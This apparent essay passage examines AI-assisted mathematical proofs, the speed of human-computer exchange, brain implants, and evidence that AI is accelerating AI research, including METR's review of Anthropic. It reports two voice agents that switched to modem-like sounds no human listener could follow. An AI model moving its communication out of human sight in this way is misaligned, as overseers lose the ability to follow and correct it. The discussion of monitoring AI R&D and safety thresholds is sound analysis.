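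*Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of how it did this. About 10,000 agents worked at once, in groups that tried different versions of the problem. They first obtained a result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and fed it back into the search. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, pooled what the groups had learned. The agents had a proposed solution after 88 hours and a checked Lean proof 17 hours later.

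The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa devised the method. Scientific American reports that they saw a way to break the equations using only the outside force, which others had often overlooked. Tao (2026) describes the method as building a solution in stages. Each stage adds small, rapid ripples to the existing flow, which amplifies them until they dominate, just in time for the next stage.

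Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been following the same route for almost a year with help from Claude and Codex. On 15 August they had a breakthrough on the Euler equations. They then heard rumours about OpenAI, contacted the company, and learned that it had a team working on a related problem in a similar way, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

Buckmaster did not believe a model could have found such an unusual route within days, given only the problem statement. He asked whether the pair's private Codex sessions had informed OpenAI's work. OpenAI denies having seen their work and says Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

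If OpenAI is right, its agents got further in less than four days than two experts working with AI had in nearly a year. But the agents may have had a valuable hint if Buckmaster is right, because knowing which route works saves most of the searching. The theorem is correct either way, but until someone settles the dispute, it is weaker evidence that AI can do without experts than the August result is.

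Torres cites a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's written proof. The computer check therefore confirms the theorem, but not the argument people would read to understand it.

### Experts who improved or steered the AI's work

In theoretical computer science, two specialists improved an AI's finished proof. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted two assumptions on which researchers had based many claims that other problems have no fast solution. 3SUM is the problem of finding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The first assumption was that no method could do this in substantially fewer than n² steps. The second was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps.

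The new methods reduce the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first reduction saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the practical benefit is negligible. But the assumptions ruled out even an improvement this small. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams says that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that the two authors simplified and strengthened it. The authors therefore improved a proof that they and their colleagues had been unable to find, though the model might have made some of the same improvements if asked.

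On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. Their result is stronger than OpenAI's, because the fluid reaches infinite speed by itself. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines the Navier–Stokes proof. The proof starts with a computed, approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Rigorous estimates then show that an exact solution exists close to it. Specialists had thought this approach might work, so the general strategy did not have to come from the AI. Tao describes the AI use as heavy, which leaves open how Alpöge, Buckmaster and the AI divided the remaining work.

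### What Alpöge and Claude each did on the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. The method also proves the generalised version, which extends the claim to a large family of related functions. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's note explaining who did what.

Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, number systems that resemble the ordinary numbers but are easier to work with. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses functions that equal zero "with multiplicity" at certain points, as x² does at 0, where both the function and its slope are zero. This has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because it would require something like differentiating them.

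Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and says he "guided us to the right situation" for trying the same thing on the full problem. He and Claude then considered chaining together theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, so that each would imitate multiplicity. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, which would mean a thousand links for primes up to a million.

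Alpöge expected this step to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and says there were tens of others like it. He says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge and Claude also formalized the argument in Lean. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result on Stepanov determinants, to 16 November, so the proof may also have benefited from another company's AI.

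Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, which might incline him to give it too much credit. Outside commentators give more weight to his own contribution. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) goes further in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, arguing that current AI could not have done it alone.

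The closest thing to a test of this is Sumner's attempt in August, when Claude worked on the same hypothesis without a mathematician and failed. In November it succeeded while working with Alpöge. That fits Marcus's view, but the later model may have been better, and OpenAI's October results did not exist in August. Isolating Alpöge's contribution would require running the November model without him, with the same computing power and published papers.

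### A proof that nobody has read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge did not publish a written version because, Torres reports, the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge's brief description of the proof baffled experts. One told Quanta Magazine that "it reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take the claim seriously.

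The day after the announcement, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they list four things they checked:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
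3. The code proves that exact statement and has not quietly altered it. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's own checker accepted the proof, as did several others written separately in different programming languages.

AI also helped with the checking. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) says he used Claude Code to run his checks, which covered all 175,187 parts of the code. The proof checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever runs them, so the AI was not judging its own work.

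AI also helped check human work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, readers using AI models took about eight hours to report problems in it.

Nobody has yet explained the new proof to other mathematicians. This matters because mathematicians valued the Navier–Stokes problem mainly for the new methods they hoped to develop while solving it. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers already simulate fluids well and would gain little from knowing whether the equations can blow up. He worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

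So far, experts have done much of the explaining. In August Alpöge used Claude to show that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that one can consistently label its points with triplets of complex numbers. Mathematicians had been looking for such a structure, or for a proof that none exists, since 1947, and an influential 1996 paper had wrongly claimed that there was none. Konstantin Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that one specialist called the write-up "so poorly written that it will take a while to check" and that another, Phillip Engel, wrote a clearer version. Human experts have also explained the quasi-Riemann proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

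### Who gets the credit

The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, calls for authors to disclose their use of AI and says that credit and responsibility should stay with people. AI companies credit their papers differently. OpenAI has put only its own name on its recent papers, Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

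Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers on OpenAI's disproof in May of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Gowers noted that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution. By that standard, Bombieri would get no credit for the August result on the zeta function, though Claude could not have found it without his paper. Human mathematicians rely on earlier work in the same way.

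David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, sees the difficulty as the separation of jobs that an author used to do together: having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and answering questions. In the Riemann case, Claude had many of the ideas, Alpöge takes responsibility, and so far neither has given an explanation that other experts can follow. Hexagon, a new website for mathematical papers, now asks contributors how much of their paper they understand.

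### Work that no computer can check

Most research has no exact question and no program that can confirm the answer. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks of this kind from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees.

No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

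On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. In the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, Claude discarded 650 ideas before it found something that worked. A likely reason is that people can test a mathematical idea and see that it fails, but they have no comparable test for a mediocre report. Epoch's models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to compare and choose would not have solved the problem.

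The test covers one organisation's work, and Epoch's staff know what Epoch wants better than any model can learn from instructions. A model that falls short on every task could still save its user a lot of time. But the standard is demanding for the blending argument, because employees at an AI research group presumably use AI themselves. If they do, people working with AI are still ahead of AI alone in this kind of research.

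### Where people still add something

AI is now better than unaided specialists at settling at least some precisely stated problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In several cases, it needed only the question. Specialists who use AI may still be ahead on the hardest problems, since people working with AI settled both the Riemann hypothesis and the unforced Navier–Stokes problem. They could also improve the algorithms an AI had found. In open-ended research, Epoch's staff are ahead of every model Epoch tested.

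Mathematicians also contribute differently from doctors who overrule a diagnosis. Lean now catches the mistakes, so a mathematician doesn't need to be good at spotting them. Alpöge's main contribution came earlier, when he chose which ideas to combine and where to try them. Experts also contribute afterwards, by working out what a proof means and which questions it opens up.

It is unclear how long this will last. In chess, people and computers together beat either alone for 15 to 30 years. In mathematics, AI was solving some major problems with little human help within months of the first such results. A week before the Riemann proof, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected one in 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't update their predictions often.

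## How fast brains and machines can exchange information

People who work with AI mostly type or dictate what they want and read what comes back. A mathematician may have the key idea for a proof, but still has to type or say it before the AI can use it. The argument that people will blend with AI depends on this exchange being fast enough for the person's contribution to keep mattering. Some supporters of the argument doubt that it will stay fast enough, and want to connect brains directly to computers.

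### Ten bits per second

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among eight equally likely options therefore carries three bits. If some options are likelier than others, the choice carries less information on average, because an observer could often have guessed it. The average is called the entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each option, and the sum covers all options. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time gives about 0.47 bits.

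*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses this measure to estimate how much information people handle when they act. The estimate includes only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

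Slow fingers could explain that figure, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. In one, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. Specifying how a cube is scrambled takes about 65 bits, and a recent record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Champions at memorising cards and binary digits take in between 5 and 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second.

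The exact figure depends on how one counts. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts sounds but only about 13 if one counts words, according to research cited in *What Needs to be Known* (2025). To compare people with AI, it is simplest to apply the typist's rule of five characters per word and one bit per character to everything:

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
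|---|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 | 4 |
| Typing, expert | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking at a pace that suits listeners | 160 | 13 |
| Reading non-fiction silently | 238 | 20 |
| AI model writing 100 tokens per second | 4,500 | 375 |

The average typing speed comes from a study of 168,000 volunteers. The reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), which pooled 190 studies. Tokens are the pieces of words that AI models work with, and 100 tokens make about 75 words. Leading models commonly write 50 to 200 tokens per second, and specialised chips can make some models much faster.

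At 100 tokens per second, a model writes about 19 times as fast as a person reads. Many copies can also work at once. If the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem all wrote at that speed, a person would need more than 50 hours to read one second of their output.

### What the estimate leaves out

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be "vastly higher" if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that describing the position of 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each, takes about 465 bits per second. This is too high for real posture, since joints tend to move together, but the general point is right. Sauerbrei still thought the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks,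 which include directing an AI.

Bits also don't measure how valuable a message is. Alpöge's idea of combining two techniques to attack the Riemann hypothesis might fit into 300 characters, which an expert could type in half a minute. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a few words can convey a great deal when both sides share a language, a history and a situation. An AI model trained on the mathematical literature shares much of a mathematician's background, so a short hint can redirect a large amount of work.

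People can therefore give an AI useful direction at 10 bits per second, but they can't follow its work in detail at that speed.

### How a device reads the brain

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. In Neuralink's system, a surgeon places an implant in the skull and a robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The implant has about a thousand electrodes. Aleph, which is developing a rival method, says in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that this many electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain.

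A program called a decoder turns the spikes into movement or words. To train a decoder for a cursor, researchers ask the user to try to move a hand towards targets on a screen. The decoder learns which patterns of spikes go with which directions and speeds, and then moves the cursor to match.

To train a speech decoder, the user tries to say known sentences. The decoder learns to estimate, many times a second, which sound the user is attempting. A language model then chooses the words that best fit both those sounds and ordinary English.

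Speech decoders have had to trade speed against accuracy. In 2023 a Stanford team reached 62 words per minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but got about one word in four wrong. A team in San Francisco reached 78 words per minute that year with a similar error rate and a much smaller vocabulary. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, got 97.5 per cent of words right for a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, but he conversed at only about 32 words per minute. All three were slower than ordinary speech, though the two faster ones were faster than the average typist.

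Cursor control with a brain implant has come closer to normal speed. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive its implant, had reached 8 bits per second on a test of clicking squares in a grid. The company's engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. The result is impressive for someone who can't move his hands, but it isn't evidence that an implant lets people exceed the usual human rate.

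### Neuralink and Merge Labs in late 2026

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is meant to provide the main evidence for approving a device. More than 30 people had received the company's implant by then. Silverman notes that the FDA has not approved the implant itself, and that the announcement didn't give the trial's size or length.

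Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials of brain implants for controlling devices and for speech, and a planned trial for vision. All are for people with severe disabilities, so they won't test whether an implant helps a healthy person keep up with AI.

Neuralink has also patented a more ambitious design, though a patent doesn't show that it works in people. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that are grown outside the body and laid on the surface of the brain so that they grow into it. A camera or electrodes would record their activity, and light would stimulate them.

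Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, is at a much earlier stage. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, partly from OpenAI, and had a research programme but no product at the time. It plans to connect to neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without putting electrodes into brain tissue.

Other companies also want to avoid surgery. Kurzweil became an adviser to one of them, Subsense, whose system would involve snorting nanoparticles (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Aleph uses ultrasound to track blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. Ultrasound can cover far more of the brain than electrodes can, but blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural spikes that last about a millisecond, so this method is poorly suited to fast communication.

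### Why writing to the brain is harder

A decoder only needs some brain signals that reliably correlate with what the user is trying to do. To write to the brain, a device must make the right neurons fire in the right pattern, which requires knowing what the pattern means in that particular brain.

Sending information into the brain works best for the senses, because scientists know roughly what signals the ears and eyes send. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve from the ear, have given some hearing to more than a million people. Vision has been harder to restore. Zheng and Meister called one line of retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful" because every patient remained legally blind. A newer type did better in a trial published in 2025, in which 26 of the 32 people assessed after a year could read noticeably more letters on an eye chart than before.

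These devices replace a missing input and leave the brain to interpret it. Nobody knows what pattern of spikes would give someone an understanding of a proof. Skills pose a further problem. Jiang explains that a pianist's brain activity, if copied into another person, would have to suit that person's hands, muscles, senses and past experience, all of which differ from the pianist's.

### Musk's bandwidth problem and Bostrom's reply

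Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, says its long-term purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI". He thinks people have a "bandwidth problem" because communicating through fingers is "just too slow". Pugnet (2026) similarly argues in *Phase Lock* that AI is becoming more capable while people still try to steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks. On this view, people think much faster than they can type, so a direct brain-computer link would let them steer AI at closer to its own speed.

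Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, which may feel like being able to do them all at once, but people do them one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead of having surgery. Someone who types at the average speed could triple their output by dictating.

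Jiang is less certain, because nearly all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, and their thoughts might run faster than their actions. But a decoder that read those thoughts would also pick up words the person had considered and rejected, and the person would have to spend time choosing which to send. An implant might help more by detecting a reaction, such as Ana's sense that something is wrong with a piece of code, before she puts it into words. The AI could then stop sooner, but Ana would be no better at noticing faults.

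Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence* that sending more data into the brain would do little to help people think or learn faster unless the parts that interpret it were also upgraded. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to making sense of them. The parts that would need upgrading make up almost the whole brain, so replacing them would amount to building artificial general intelligence. Bostrom also notes that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so there is no common format for downloading them.

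The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports Bostrom. At 300 words a page, reading its 250,000 pages of drafts would take over 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. An implant that delivered every page instantly would save that time, but experts would probably still struggle to understand the proof, since they were baffled even by Alpöge's brief description, which they could read in minutes.

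The remaining option is to improve the brain itself. Chalmers thought enhanced people might discover further enhancements and so begin their own intelligence explosion, but he doubted it could go far while they kept a biological core.

He had blamed the speed of brain tissue and perhaps the brain's layout, and Zheng and Meister's findings suggest that the layout is the more immediate limit. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as the whole person, and the brain has tens of billions of neurons. Nobody knows why people still pursue only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. If scientists found the cause and could change it, an enhanced brain might improve much more than now seems possible, but no implant in human trials is designed to make such a change.

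### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and an AI can do 90 of those hours of work 100 times as fast. The AI finishes its part in 0.9 hours. The other 10 hours still need a person, so the project takes 10.9 hours, about 9 times less than before. In general:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original work that needs a person, and s is how many times faster the AI does the rest. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that can only partly be split among processors. With h at 0.1, the speed-up cannot exceed 10, because even an infinitely fast AI would leave a person 10 of every 100 hours of the original work.

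| Share that needs a person | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the 100-hour project, the AI spends 92 per cent of the time waiting for the person, so making it ten times faster would barely help. Cutting the human work from ten hours to one would make the project more than five times faster, and removing the last hour would then double its speed. If the AI were 1,000 times faster than people, removing that last hour would make the project 11 times faster. A company therefore gains more from removing people from the process as its AI improves.

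The formula assumes that the AI is idle while the person works. It could work on other projects in the meantime, but each would also need ten hours of someone's time. One person working 40 hours a week could complete only four projects a week, however many AI systems were available.

Freestyle chess teams faced this problem when their human members used up time that a lone engine spent calculating. Game organisers can protect human players, and Zheng and Meister note that AI players in StarCraft tournaments have had to slow down to a rate of action that humans can sustain. Companies competing for customers have no organiser to impose such a limit.

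AI systems also have little reason to communicate at a human pace when no person is involved. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents switched from English to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow, after each learned that the other was an AI. Removing a person from one step can therefore make it harder for anyone to rejoin the process.

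Keeping the person is still worthwhile when they prevent more harm than the delay causes. Suppose Ana spends an hour reviewing a change to her company's software, which costs $200 in total, including the delay. If she has a 2 per cent chance of catching a fault that would have cost $50,000, her review is worth $1,000 on average. If a better model reduces that chance to 0.2 per cent, the review is worth only $100, which is less than it costs. Any correct changes she rejects reduce its value further.

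The review would still be worth an hour if the fault could cost $5 million, so it makes sense to keep people involved in decisions where mistakes are very expensive or impossible to undo. It also makes sense where something else is causing the delay. If a drug trial takes a year, a doctor can spend a week checking the AI's analysis of earlier data while the trial runs, without delaying the results.

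## Whether AI that improves AI would leave people behind

AI can already do some of the work of AI research. A better AI can therefore help produce the next one, and people would have to keep pace with something that speeds up its own progress.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

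I. J. Good thought people would first need to understand more about the brain or human thought. AI developers have made a lot of progress without that understanding, by training large networks on enormous amounts of data. He could be wrong about how people would build such a machine and still be right about what would happen next.

### Three premises and the thesis they need

Chalmers split the argument into three premises:

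1. Equivalence: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Extension: soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (AI+).
3. Amplification: soon after that, there will be superintelligence (AI++).

One of his arguments for equivalence is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

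Whether people can extend an AI depends on how they build it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Copying a brain in software is not obviously extendible, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. This supports the premise, since today's AI is built with machine learning.

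Amplification is Good's feedback loop. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if an AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the best system it can build must be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its designer could build.

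Chalmers saw several ways for this to fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level, though it would be odd if evolution had stopped just short of one. More intelligent systems might not be better designers. Or returns might diminish, which he considered perhaps the most serious obstacle. In his example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, so the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

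He replied that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects among people. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This example shows that talent matters, but not whether the tenth improvement to a technology is as easy to find as the first.

Chalmers thought that the likeliest obstacle was motivation. People, or the AI systems themselves, might decide not to build the next generation.

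### How quickly one doubling follows another

A simple model shows what diminishing returns do to the loop. Let S be the quality of AI software and E the total research effort that has gone into it so far:

S = E^r

The exponent r measures how strongly quality increases with total effort. Doubling the effort doubles quality if r is 1, multiplies it by only 1.6 if r is 0.7, and multiplies it by 2.3 if r is 1.2.

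Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that AI twice as good does research twice as fast. To double S, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI supplies that effort at twice the rate. So:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table shows the time needed for ten doublings, which would make the software about a thousand times better.

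| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year | Ten doublings, if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 years | 13 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 10 months |

The feedback comes entirely from AI doing the research. If a fixed number of people did the research at a constant rate, each doubling would take 1.78 times as long as the last, even with r at 1.2.

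Acceleration can be gradual. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the thousandfold improvement still takes more than six years, long enough for institutions as slow as school systems to notice the change. The time it takes depends about as much on the starting pace as on r.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, put it at about 1.2 but thought it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier put it at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess engine. Researchers can't observe r directly and have to estimate both the quality of the software and the effort behind it. r could also fall once the easy improvements are gone.

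### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose that research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that quadrupling both would quadruple the pace, but quadrupling labour alone would only double it. If the supply of chips stays fixed, AI that is twice as good then makes research only 1.4 times as fast. Each doubling now takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before. With r at 1.2, that is 1.26 times as long, so progress slows down. It would speed up only if r exceeded 2.

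The same estimate of r can therefore lead to a prediction of an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Those who expect an explosion point out that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and that a better researcher wastes fewer of them. Companies also keep buying chips. Sceptics answer that some ideas work only at large scale, so researchers can't test them in small experiments.

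Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 with a decade of data from four AI companies. Labour and computing power could readily replace each other in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the growing size of the leading experiments. Because the past data fit both views, evidence from companies that now use AI heavily in their own research is especially valuable.

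### How much AI speeds up programmers

The most rigorous way to measure the effect of AI is to decide at random which tasks people may use it for. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

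A later round had a different result, and METR (2026) concluded that newer tools probably do speed programmers up. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though either difference could be due to chance. The true gain was probably larger. As AI improved, many programmers no longer wanted to work without it, so they stayed out of the trial or did not submit the tasks on which it would have helped them most.

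Surveys avoid that problem, but the first trial showed how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves them. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a report on the risks of its models, METR (2026) judged the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Working faster is also different from producing more of value. METR (2026) explains in its survey design that people with AI may take on extra tasks simply because AI does them quickly. If Ana's model lets her write ten small utilities in the time one used to take, she has worked ten times as fast, but perhaps nobody needed the other nine.

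### Evidence from inside one company

Anthropic has published more about its use of AI than most companies. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's production code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

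Code is a poor measure of research, so Anthropic has proposed others. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee it and where the computing power goes. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that by this measure Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development.

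None of these figures shows how much faster the models are improving. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews with staff, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

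They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On a combined index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times what it was before.

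The estimate has several weaknesses. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same index give a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9, and when the evaluators included models from all developers it was only 1.4. A company's models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models can't easily explain the whole speed-up here, since companies had already introduced them during METR's baseline period.

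Readers can't check the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) stresses this and notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A story about AI that builds better AI could help that sale. Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the report. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says it took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

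An earlier episode counts against the idea that Anthropic was exaggerating. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic had a reason to stay below two, because its safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed that threshold.

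### What a doubling implies about the researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. The argument goes like this:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
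2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it might be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with the calculation, but the same kind of evidence misled the programmers in the first trial. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must speed up 6.25 times if it matters as much as experiments do, but only 3.7 times if it counts for 70 per cent.

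Under the slow-partner formula, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if less than a tenth of the original work still has to wait for a person. Anthropic's researchers might still choose the direction and catch serious mistakes, but they would do so in a small part of the time the work once took.

It is less clear whether this speed-up will feed on itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluators saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of bottlenecks. One company's progress over one year can show that AI is speeding up research, but not that r is above 1, because that requires knowing what happens over several rounds of improvement.

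### Forecasts for 2027 and later

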